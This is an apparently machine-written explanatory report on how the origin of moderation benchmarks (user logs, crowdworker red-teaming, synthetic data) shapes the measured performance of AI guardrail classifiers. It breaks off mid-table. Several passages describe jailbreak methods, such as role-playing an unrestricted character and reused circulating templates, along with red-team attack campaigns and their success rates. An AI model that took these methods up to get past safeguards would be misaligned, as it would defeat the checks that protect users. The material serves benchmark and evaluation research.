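# How the Origin of Moderation Benchmarks Affects Measured Guardrail Performance

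## Guardrail models, moderation benchmarks and how scores are computed

A guardrail model, or guard, is a classifier that judges whether text entering or leaving an AI system is harmful. Developers compare guards by their scores on moderation benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts already labelled harmful or harmless. Ordinary users typed some of these texts into a chatbot, researchers and paid writers wrote others to provoke one, and language models wrote many of the rest. A guard's score can change a great deal from one benchmark to another, so a benchmark's origin affects what its scores mean.

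### What a guard reads and returns

A guard can check the user's prompt, the main model's response, or both. Checking the prompt allows the guard to block it before the main model uses any computing power to answer. Checking the response may catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that some products check only one side, and that a single guard can score both prompt and response in one call. According to the model card for Meta's Llama Guard 4 hosted by NVIDIA, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering responses did in some of Meta's internal tests, but it also made the system refuse more often. A guard that reads only responses lets through any safe answer the main model gives to a harmful prompt.

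Llama Guard 4 has one of the simplest formats. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the unsafe categories, followed by the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message from one side. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. The conversation must omit the response when the guard is judging a prompt, but it must include the prompt when the guard is judging a response, because a reply such as "about two hundred grams" is meaningless without the question.

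Other guards in use in 2026 return more than that, or something different. Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, has a third verdict, "controversial". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and a policy. It labels the prompt and any response separately. Granite Guardian answers yes or no to a stated criterion. IBM supplies criteria such as violence and jailbreaking (attempts to defeat a model's safety training), and users can write their own. The 8-billion-parameter version on Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page can answer immediately or reason first.

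WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an older guardrail model that papers as recent as *PGuard* (2026) still use as a baseline. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They made refusal a separate judgment because a harmless response is not always a refusal. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless.

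Every guard applies a safety policy, the written rules that define which content counts as harmful, but developers can supply that policy either through training or at run time. Traditionally, they label thousands of examples under a policy and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer the rules from the examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input at run time, along with the content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Granite Guardian's custom criteria and Nemotron's custom-policy mode work in much the same way. Llama Guard 4 falls between the two approaches because Meta trained it on fourteen fixed categories, but developers can rewrite the category descriptions in the template.

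Supplying the policy at run time is more flexible, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. Run-time policies also complicate benchmarking, because the score depends on both the guard and the policy text. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its guard internal policies on one benchmark and a short hand-written prompt on another. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for the same guard and used it unchanged on three benchmarks. A gap between their results on a shared benchmark could come from the policy wording alone.

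### From verdicts to scores

To score a guard, an evaluator runs it over the labelled texts and counts four outcomes, treating "harmful" as the positive class. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

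The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, is TP / (TP + FP) = 80/125 = 0.64.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 45/900 = 0.05. Some evaluators report specificity instead, which is one minus this rate.
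- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/225 = 0.71.

F1 is usually the main reported score. Accuracy would make the guard here look better than it is, at 93.5%, because a guard that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the 855 true negatives. However, F1 changes with prevalence, the share of harmful texts in the set, even when the guard's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed.

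A low F1 score also doesn't show whether a guard misses too many toxic messages or wrongly flags too many others. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested older moderation tools on messages from a public chatbot. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 20.6%, with a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so it was usually right when it flagged a message but missed most of the toxic ones. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had an F1 of 11.6%. It caught 77.3% of the toxic messages, but its precision was 6.3%, so most of the messages it flagged were not toxic.

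The false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts the evaluator picks. NVIDIA estimated the rate for Nemotron on three general question-answering benchmarks, assuming that everything in them is safe, and got 3%, 6% and 0.1%. These figures are reassuring for ordinary material, but a developer can learn little from them about harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where false positives are most likely to annoy legitimate users.

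Many guardrail verdicts are based on a numerical score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that the probability of the model's first output token serves as the "unsafe" score, which a decision threshold turns into a yes or no. Suppose the evaluator in the example above raises the threshold, and the guard now catches 60 harmful prompts and wrongly flags only 9 harmless ones. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60, precision rises to 0.87, and the false-positive rate drops from 5% to 1%. F1 is still 0.71, even though the guard would now behave quite differently in a product.

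Studies set thresholds differently. Lin and colleagues used each provider's recommended settings to avoid tuning the tools to their own data, while *PGuard* calibrates thresholds on a held-out validation set. A measure that covers all thresholds at once would avoid the problem, but Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) decided against one when they compared 19 guards in *POLY-GUARD*, because several commercial guards expose no score and the team saw no clear evidence that token probabilities are calibrated estimates of harm. They reported recall, false-positive rate and F1 on the final verdicts.

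Evaluators must still convert those verdicts into a common form. *DARWIN* (2026) includes a table of conversion rules. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rule is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No"; for YuFeng-XGuard, it is to count any policy-risk code as unsafe. *UniGuard* (2026) likewise maps every guard's labels to safe or unsafe. The choice of mapping can change which guard ranks first. For example, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

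Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for that version over seven English prompt benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The 90.0 uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scores higher on each benchmark. In the same table, using one mode throughout gives an average of 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. An operator who adjusts the guard to a known policy may fairly count some of the gain from switching modes, but nobody can choose the mode by its score when traffic is unlabelled.

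### The four parts of provenance

A benchmark's origin has four parts: who wrote the texts and why, how the benchmark's makers selected them, who labelled them, and which policy the labellers followed. People often reduce these to one word, such as "real" or "synthetic", which tends to mislead.

Rao and colleagues, for example, drew WildGuardTest's 1,725 test pairs from synthetic material only, although Artificial Analysis lists the benchmark's data as "synthetic + human-written". That label fits the training part of WildGuardMix, the larger collection to which the test set belongs. The training part combines synthetic plain prompts, synthetic adversarial prompts (worded to disguise a harmful request or to resemble prompts that do), real chat logs and prompts written by human annotators. For the test set, GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and a rewriting procedure then turned some of them into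 adversarial ones with tactics mined from real users' conversations. Three human annotators labelled each pair.

This kind of mixing is common. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a guard on real production traffic, plus a few harmless cases that the defending team added where the traffic had too few. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, which merges nine existing datasets and relabels everything under one list of 15 categories. A ToxicChat message in GuardZoo has its original author and motive but a different labeller and policy. The table below therefore keeps the parts separate.

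| Benchmark | Who wrote the texts, and why | Selection | Labeller and policy | Size | Judged unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (2023) | Users of the public Vicuna chatbot, for their own purposes | Random sample of first messages from two weeks of logs | Four researchers, with an automatic filter for likely harmless texts; a published definition of undesired content | 10,166 | Prompt |
| XSTest (2023) | Researchers, to expose needless refusals | Hand-built contrast set: 250 safe prompts, 200 unsafe | The researchers, by construction | 450 | Prompt |
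| XSTest-Resp (2024) | Researchers (prompts) and language models (responses) | Random sample of responses to XSTest prompts, minus items without annotator agreement | Human annotators; WildGuard's definitions of harm and refusal | 446 for harm, 449 for refusal | Response |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | Language models, on researchers' instructions | Test split of the synthetic plain and adversarial pairs | Three annotators per pair, majority vote; WildGuard's 13 risk categories | 1,725 pairs | Prompt and response |
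| GuardSet-X (2025, first released as Poly-Guard) | Language models with weak safety training, on instructions to break a given rule; safe counterparts on the same topics | Safe and unsafe examples from eight domains, some with added attacks | Labels from the generating instructions; more than 150 published policies | Over 100,000 | Statements, requests and conversations |
| GuardZoo (2026) | Mixed: the authors of nine earlier datasets | Merger with a balance of safe and unsafe items | Several language models, with human adjudication; 15 shared categories | 32,460 | Varies with the source dataset |

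Several other datasets appear in almost every comparison. Qwen Team uses OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and SimpleSafetyTests to test how guards classify prompts, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails for responses, and Aegis 2.0 and HarmBench for both. Evaluations that name the same benchmark may still use different texts from it. Artificial Analysis ran guards on all 5,083 messages in the test half of ToxicChat, whereas Lin and colleagues computed their scores only on the human-annotated part of that half.

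In Qwen Team's results, the ranking of WildGuard and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma depends on the benchmark. Their F1 scores are close on ToxicChat, at 70.8 for WildGuard and 69.4 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma leads by 82.1 to 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, while WildGuard leads by 88.9 to 54.2 on the prompts of WildGuardTest. These differences could come from the guards or from how people made the benchmarks.

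Several factors could be responsible in this case. The test sets differ in their wording and in their share of harmful prompts. WildGuardTest comes from the same pipeline as WildGuard's own training data. The policies also differ, and Rao and colleagues warn that guards built on other definitions of harm may score lower on their test. Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, on NVIDIA's site, omits competing guards because they typically follow other policies. It gives results on an in-house test set, with a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for English responses. Omitting competitors is defensible, but it leaves a developer who has to choose a guard with nothing to compare.

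## Benchmarks drawn from the logs of real users

A user-log benchmark is a sample of what people typed into a working AI system, with labels added afterwards. Nobody wrote these texts to test a guardrail, so they should resemble ordinary traffic better than invented prompts do. The resemblance depends on who used the system and how researchers chose messages from its logs.

### How researchers built ToxicChat

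Lin and colleagues drew ToxicChat's first messages at random from conversations on the public Vicuna demo dated 30 March to 12 April 2023. They removed non-English text, noisy content and prompts of fewer than three words, and masked personal details such as phone numbers.

Four of the researchers labelled a trial batch of 720 messages and found that about 7% were toxic. To avoid reading thousands more messages that were mostly harmless, they used Perspective API, a tool trained on online comments that gives each text a toxicity score. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective misses nearly all the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, but a very low score is still a good sign that a message is harmless. Lin and colleagues therefore labelled every message scoring below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In the trial batch, this rule would have missed one of the 48 toxic messages.

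They then applied the rule to a first batch of 7,599 messages. It labelled 4,668 as non-toxic, and the researchers read the other 2,931. They then labelled another 2,756 messages entirely by hand to enlarge the test set. Two people reviewed each message, the group discussed any disagreements, and they used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed. They also added a separate label for jailbreaks, because the trial had turned up messages that used harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot, for example by asking it to play a character with no restrictions. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

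According to the announcement by Lin and colleagues, people annotated 5,634 of these messages, and the filter alone labeled the rest, about 45%. All of the filter's labels are "non-toxic", so the human-annotated part has a much higher share of harmful messages. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), for example, tests a guard on the 2,853 human-annotated messages in the test half, of which 362 (12.7%) are harmful. An evaluator who uses the whole test half adds about 2,200 messages that were easy for a classifier to label non-toxic.

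The filter can also produce wrong labels. If it missed a toxic message, a guard that catches the message is scored as having made a false positive. A miss rate of one in 48 would leave about 11 such messages in the first batch, but 48 is a small sample. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would leave about 60.

ToxicChat exists in more than one version, and some labels appear to differ between them. The announcement gives the same total as the paper but slightly higher rates, 7.18% toxic and 1.78% jailbreaks, which amounts to about eight more toxic labels. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* uses a release called version 0124. Such small revisions hardly change the overall rate, but with only 362 harmful test messages, changing ten labels can move a guard's recall by almost three percentage points. Evaluators should therefore state which version they used. They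 should also state how they combined the toxicity and jailbreak labels. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* counts a prompt as harmful if either label is positive, while *CourtGuard* (2026) warns that merging them can cause disagreements, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak.

### The cost of labelling rare harm

ToxicChat has an unusually high share of harmful messages for a sample of real traffic. If only 1% of a chatbot's messages were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 harmful ones. Labelling the sample would take about 170 hours of work if two people each spent 30 seconds on every message. With 100 harmful examples, a measured recall of 80% would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 40,000 labelled messages.

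Individual types of harm are rarer still. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. They found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so finding 100 examples by random sampling would require labeling about 250,000 prompts. Even ToxicChat has only about 180 jailbreaks, roughly half of them in the test set, so detecting one more raises a guard's jailbreak recall by about one percentage point.

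Privacy also makes real users' logs harder to label. Lin and colleagues did the labelling themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the logs could still contain personal information and they wanted annotators they could trust with sensitive material.

Automatic filters save much of this work, but even a filter with a low error rate can miss a noticeable share of the harmful items. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a similar approach for discussions between programmers. A language model labelled the conversations, and a second automatic step flagged the labels that were probably wrong so that people could review them. To check the remaining labels, reviewers read 5,000 unflagged conversations and found 11 errors, four of which were toxic conversations labelled as non-toxic. Four in 5,000 is only 0.08%, but in a collection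 where 1% of the items are harmful, that would be 8% of the harmful items.

### Active learning and OpenAI's moderation set

Developers can find harmful examples more efficiently through active learning, in which they use their current model to choose the texts most worth labelling. Markov and colleagues began with a large random batch of text from OpenAI's live services, masked personal information and scored every text with their latest classifier. They then selected some texts at random, some that scored high for a harmful category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They reweighted this selection to make it more varied.

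Only 3.4% of randomly sampled texts contained anything undesired, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. The share containing self-harm content was 0.09% in the random sample and 1.85% in the active learning sample. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier over three rounds, adding about 2,000 newly labelled texts each time. Active learning improved its performance more than random sampling did in every category.

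Active learning is very useful for training, but using the same sample as a benchmark causes problems. Real users wrote every text, but harmful content is about twelve times as common as in the original traffic. Many of the harmful texts were selected because the existing classifier scored them as possibly harmful. Harmful texts that it scored as clearly safe can enter only through the random part of the selection, so the sample tends to overstate that classifier's recall. Borderline texts are also overrepresented, which can inflate the false-positive rate.

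OpenAI Moderation, the public benchmark that Qwen Team and others use, combines text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with text generated by language models. OpenAI's annotators labelled it under the company's own policy. It contains no production data. Markov and colleagues also tested their classifier on production traffic, but they withheld that test set for privacy and legal reasons.

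OpenAI Moderation is therefore not really a user-log benchmark, even though the paper's title refers to "the real world". The difference probably matters, because Markov and colleagues report that their production texts were usually much longer than those in public datasets and contained worked examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI has kept the same arrangement for its current classifier. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the company trains and tests the model on both production and public data but reports results only on public datasets.

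Researchers can also distort a public log by choosing prompts with a classifier. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and keeps only the 6,571 prompts whose responses HateBERT classified as hateful. It then runs these prompts through five other chatbots and, for each of six measures of toxicity, keeps the 1,000 that produced the most toxic responses. The resulting benchmark tests chatbots rather than guards, but it shows how much selection can change a sample of real prompts. For example, a harmful request drops out if the original chatbot politely refused it.

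In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, by contrast, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built a small moderation test from the same logs by hand-labelling 110 messages that an older version of OpenAI's classifier had failed to flag. GPT-4 achieved an F1 score, pooled across categories, of 0.71, while the next version of OpenAI's classifier scored only 0.36. Some of that gap probably comes from the selection, because it excluded every harmful message the older version had caught, and the newer version may well share some of the older one's weaknesses.

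### WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat

Three large collections provide much of the public evidence about what people ask chatbots. These raw logs have no human labels for harm, but researchers take prompts from them for benchmarks and training sets. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on its own collection and on part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later did the same for conversations that people had shared publicly.

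| Collection | How researchers obtained the conversations | Period | Conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free access to 25 chatbots, under terms of use that allow publication | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Public links that users had created on five chatbot platforms | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | 2.9% |

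The rate in WildChat is about twice as high as in the other two, but the gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat is too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues based the 3.08% on a random subset of 1,000 examples, so its margin of error is about one percentage point. The classifier may also have changed between the two studies. OpenAI's current version dates from September 2024, several months after Zhao and colleagues published their figures, and Yan and colleagues analysed conversations from as late as October 2025.

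All three rates probably understate the amount of harmful content. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's classifier missed most of the messages that people had labelled toxic. Zhao and colleagues also ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

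Zheng and colleagues report that 5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain unsafe content. This is consistent with the 3.08% in the table because they counted a whole conversation as unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it, including the chatbot's replies.

#### Consent and anonymity

WildChat's users had to accept two notices before they could chat, and the second asked for permission to publish their data. Yan and colleagues argue that people who know they are being observed may behave better than they would in private. If so, WildChat's rate of harmful messages should be lower than usual, yet it is the highest of the three.

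Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity may explain this. Their service required no account, so it could have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M didn't require an account either. The services also offered different chatbots and drew their users from different places. WildChat was on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared links to it in several Reddit communities.

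What people used WildChat for may explain much of this. The OpenAI classifier put 88.51% of the toxic user messages in its sexual category. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction, role-play and erotica. Heavy users produced much of it, including one who revised the same story in more than 30 similar conversations. If researchers sample WildChat by conversation, a few such users can supply many of the "harmful" examples, and a guard's score may depend heavily on how its policy treats erotic fiction.

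#### An audience of enthusiasts

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods they studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked for generated text, against 11.6% for Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% of WildChat and 49.2% of Copilot. Copilot is part of a search engine, so it isn't a neutral standard either. But they also found that WildChat's users behaved much more like Copilot's most active users than like its occasional ones. WildChat's more recent data contained many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. These looked like automated use, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

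LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of its users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Many used Chatbot Arena, a part of the website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The logs also contain groups of near-identical prompts that someone may have submitted with a script.

People testing a chatbot may start with their most provocative questions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the beginning of a conversation. ToxicChat contains only first messages and comes from the same Vicuna demo that supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. If its users behaved the same way, its 7% toxicity rate is higher than the rate across their whole conversations.

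#### Conversations that people chose to share

ShareChat avoids the problem of observation because researchers collected its conversations after they had ended. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for public links to conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. However, people choose which conversations to share and are likely to leave out anything embarrassing or incriminating, which would tend to remove the messages that a guard most needs to catch.

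It is unclear how much this removes. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, an older collection of shared conversations, compared with 2.9% in ShareChat. Within ShareChat, the rate ranges from 1.3% for Perplexity to 4.0% for Grok, and ChatGPT supplies over 70% of the conversations. Yan and colleagues recommend using ShareChat alongside WildChat because the two have different biases, and they caution that "Neither distribution constitutes a ground truth".

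### Jailbreaks collected in the wild

Jailbreaks are too rare in ordinary logs to provide a large test set, so some researchers collect them from online communities where people share them. *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts gathered between December 2022 and December 2023. That is about eight times as many jailbreaks as ToxicChat contains.

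These prompts are real in the sense that people wrote them to defeat working chatbots and others use them. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks in the WildChat logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent ones appeared almost 10,000 times in total.

A community collection shows which jailbreaks people post, but not how often they are used or who uses them. In WildChat, the most frequent jailbreak appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while another appeared 2,337 times and came from 531. When a benchmark samples jailbreaks from logs with such repetition, a guard that recognises one popular template can get hundreds of test items right, even if it would miss an unfamiliar jailbreak. Removing duplicates prevents this, but the test then no longer reflects how often a guard would encounter each template in practice.

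Jailbreaks also become outdated quickly, because developers train new models to resist the ones that are already public. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of their two classifiers flagged the chatbot's response. By that measure, the seven prompts succeeded 16% to 71% of the time, but these figures are for chatbots from 2023 and early 2024. Old jailbreaks are still worth blocking because attackers can easily try them, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a guard can stop new ones.

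### Age, users and privacy

ToxicChat's messages are more than three years old. They were written when many users were trying a chatbot for the first time, and more than 99% of them are in English. More recent logs include ShareChat and the larger release of WildChat, which both run into the second half of 2025 and cover many more languages. Neither comes with human labels for harm, so anyone who wants a recent benchmark has to pay for the labelling.

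Collecting more conversations from the same sources wouldn't widen the range of users. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logs from ChatGPT or Bing would represent the public better, but the companies that hold them don't release them. Researchers can publish conversations only when users have agreed to it or have already made them public. This largely limits researchers to free demos, research websites and shared links, and the people who use those are not typical of the public.

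WildChat's users agreed to publication, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) points out that their conversations often contain private or identifiable information. WildChat's creators mask personal details automatically and delete material when users ask. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* leaves the conversations out of its own data release, so other researchers must fetch the text from the official dataset. This protects users who change their minds, but a benchmark built from WildChat could lose items over time, so two teams that download it a year apart may not test on the same texts.

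User logs are the best public source for estimating how often a guard flags ordinary messages by mistake. They contain plenty of harmless prompts, including vague, misspelled and oddly phrased ones that a benchmark designer might never think of. They are much less useful for measuring recall on serious but rare harms. A guard could miss most requests about self-harm and still do well on a sample where nearly all the harmful messages are sexual. To measure recall on rare harms, researchers need prompts written for that purpose.

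## Benchmarks written by crowdworkers, red-teamers and researchers

Researchers who need more examples of a rare harm than user logs contain can ask people to write them. Some hire crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, to provoke a chatbot. Others write a few hundred prompts themselves. Either way, the researchers know why each text was written. But the benchmark can contain only what the writers thought of, which also depends on their instructions and pay.

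### Anthropic's red-teaming collection

Several datasets in current guard comparisons derive from one Anthropic project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked Anthropic's early chatbots. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

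Workers had instructions to "make the AI behave badly", be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. They saw a few example topics but could choose their own. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn the chatbot gave two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to find a fault and gave Anthropic comparisons for training later models. Most conversations had one to four turns.

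Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and they considered about 35% of attacks successful. In a memo on the project, Anthropic notes that workers judged their misinformation attacks more successful than those about digital piracy. The ratings are subjective, and reviewers who re-rated 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed.

A bigger problem for testing guards is that the ratings describe the chatbot's behaviour, not the worker's prompt. If a worker asks for bomb-making instructions and the chatbot refuses, the attack scores 0, but a guard should still flag the request. Anyone building a guard benchmark from the collection has to add new labels.

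### How the task shaped the prompts

The collection contains 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them. When reviewers tagged the sample of 1,000 by topic, the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common, perhaps because they come to mind less easily. Ganguli and colleagues also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was sensible, but it probably reduced the number of prompts about the most disturbing subjects.

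Squeamishness does not explain other gaps as easily. The chatbots' training data included some Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for a malicious program. The public dataset also lacks role-play attacks, which later became a standard kind of jailbreak. In their own informal testing, the researchers found that a chatbot would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character.

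Paying by the task encouraged some workers to use templates. They would ask for a word that starts with a given letter and insults some group, then change the letter and the group. Each version counts as a separate attack, but a guard that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

Workers also had little reason to disguise their requests. They aimed 17,739 attacks, nearly half of the total, at one model whose only safety measure was 14 example conversations showing good behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues found this model about as easy to attack as one without the examples. A typical opening from this period is "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" A guard can catch many such prompts and still miss the more elaborate ones that people write for today's models.

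Nobody asked the workers to write ordinary harmless messages. Some of their attacks were too mild to count as harmful, and these probably supply many of the harmless prompts in later datasets. A false-positive rate measured on these prompts shows how often a guard flags mild attacks, but it is weak evidence of how often the guard flags ordinary requests, such as those about recipes or homework.

### Datasets built from Anthropic's prompts

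Anthropic published the conversations in a repository called HH-RLHF, short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". This method trains a model towards the responses people prefer. The repository also holds preference data, which are pairs of responses marked with the one a worker chose. Later teams kept many of the prompts and replaced most of the rest.

#### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

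Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2023) built *BeaverTails* from the red-team conversations and a second source. They kept only the first question of each conversation and added context where the question was too short. The prompts average 13.61 words. Because the later turns are missing, the benchmark doesn't test guards on attacks that build up gradually.

Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety training, wrote several answers to each question. More than 70 crowdworkers judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm. A question about shoplifting and its answer count as safe if the answer merely warns that theft is illegal, because the warning neutralises the risk. The safe examples therefore include harmless answers to provocative questions, and a guard that reacts mainly to the question will wrongly flag many of them.

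The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled prompt-answer pairs, counting each pair once for every crowdworker who labelled it. It contains only 99,734 different pairs and 16,851 different prompts, so each prompt appears with about six answers. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

Members of the same team then made *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset with a similar design but mostly new prompts. Language models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, and three versions of Alpaca supplied the answers. People and an AI system together labelled the prompt-answer pairs, using 19 categories and three levels of severity. Guard comparisons often include both PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, but PKU-SafeRLHF draws more on BeaverTails's method than on Anthropic's text.

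The team also trained a guard on PKU-SafeRLHF. It had an F1 of 0.93 on this dataset, against 0.87 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.10 for OpenAI's moderation service. OpenAI's service had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of only 0.05. Its categories at the time covered hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, while PKU-SafeRLHF also counts economic crime, privacy violations and copyright problems. Much of the gap may therefore come from this difference in policy. The team's guard also had the advantage of training on the same kind of data.

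#### Aegis 1.0 and 2.0

NVIDIA took prompts from the preference data in HH-RLHF and used the language model Mistral to write new responses (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2024). Twelve annotators labelled about 26,500 prompts and conversations, using 13 main risk categories and a "needs caution" label for ambiguous cases. The experiments used a test set of 1,199 examples, 148 of them ambiguous. Harmful examples make up 53% of this set if "needs caution" counts as safe, and 66% if it counts as unsafe.

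The annotators gave each conversation a single label, so if a user asks how to ship a bomb and the chatbot refuses, the conversation can be labeled unsafe because of the request. The BeaverTails crowdworkers would label the same exchange safe. A guard that judges responses can therefore give the same verdict on both datasets and be right on one but wrong on the other.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) expanded the dataset to 34,248 samples, adding prompts from three other sources: jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected online, a set made with AI-assisted red-teaming, and Do-Not-Answer, a dataset for testing chatbots' safeguards. Mistral complied with so many harmful requests that the team had another model, Gemma 2, write 5,200 refusals. Human annotators probably never labelled these refusals. The paper reports 86,736 annotations and at least three per sample,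 which is enough for at most 28,912 samples. That leaves at least 5,336 samples without enough annotations, close to the number of refusals.

The team also needed separate labels for prompts and responses. They labeled a prompt unsafe whenever annotators had marked its conversation unsafe, even if the prompt looked harmless and only the response was bad. If a guard classifies such a prompt as safe, that counts as a false negative, even though the guard had no access to the response. For unsafe conversations, three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful.

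In one experiment, the team replaced the models' votes with the label of the whole conversation and trained its guard on the same texts. The guard's F1 on responses to XSTest prompts fell from 0.789 to 0.521.

However, the team had chosen the three voting models partly because their labels agreed with WildGuard's, which may favour WildGuard on Aegis 2.0. On Aegis 2.0 responses, WildGuard leads the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by 0.835 to 0.657, a gap of almost 18 points. Its lead is about five points on Aegis 2.0 prompts, five on WildGuardTest responses and four on XSTest responses. The two guards may differ for other reasons, such as how they treat refusals, but a benchmark whose labels imitate one guard's is poorly suited to comparing them.

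#### The family tree

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels and policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
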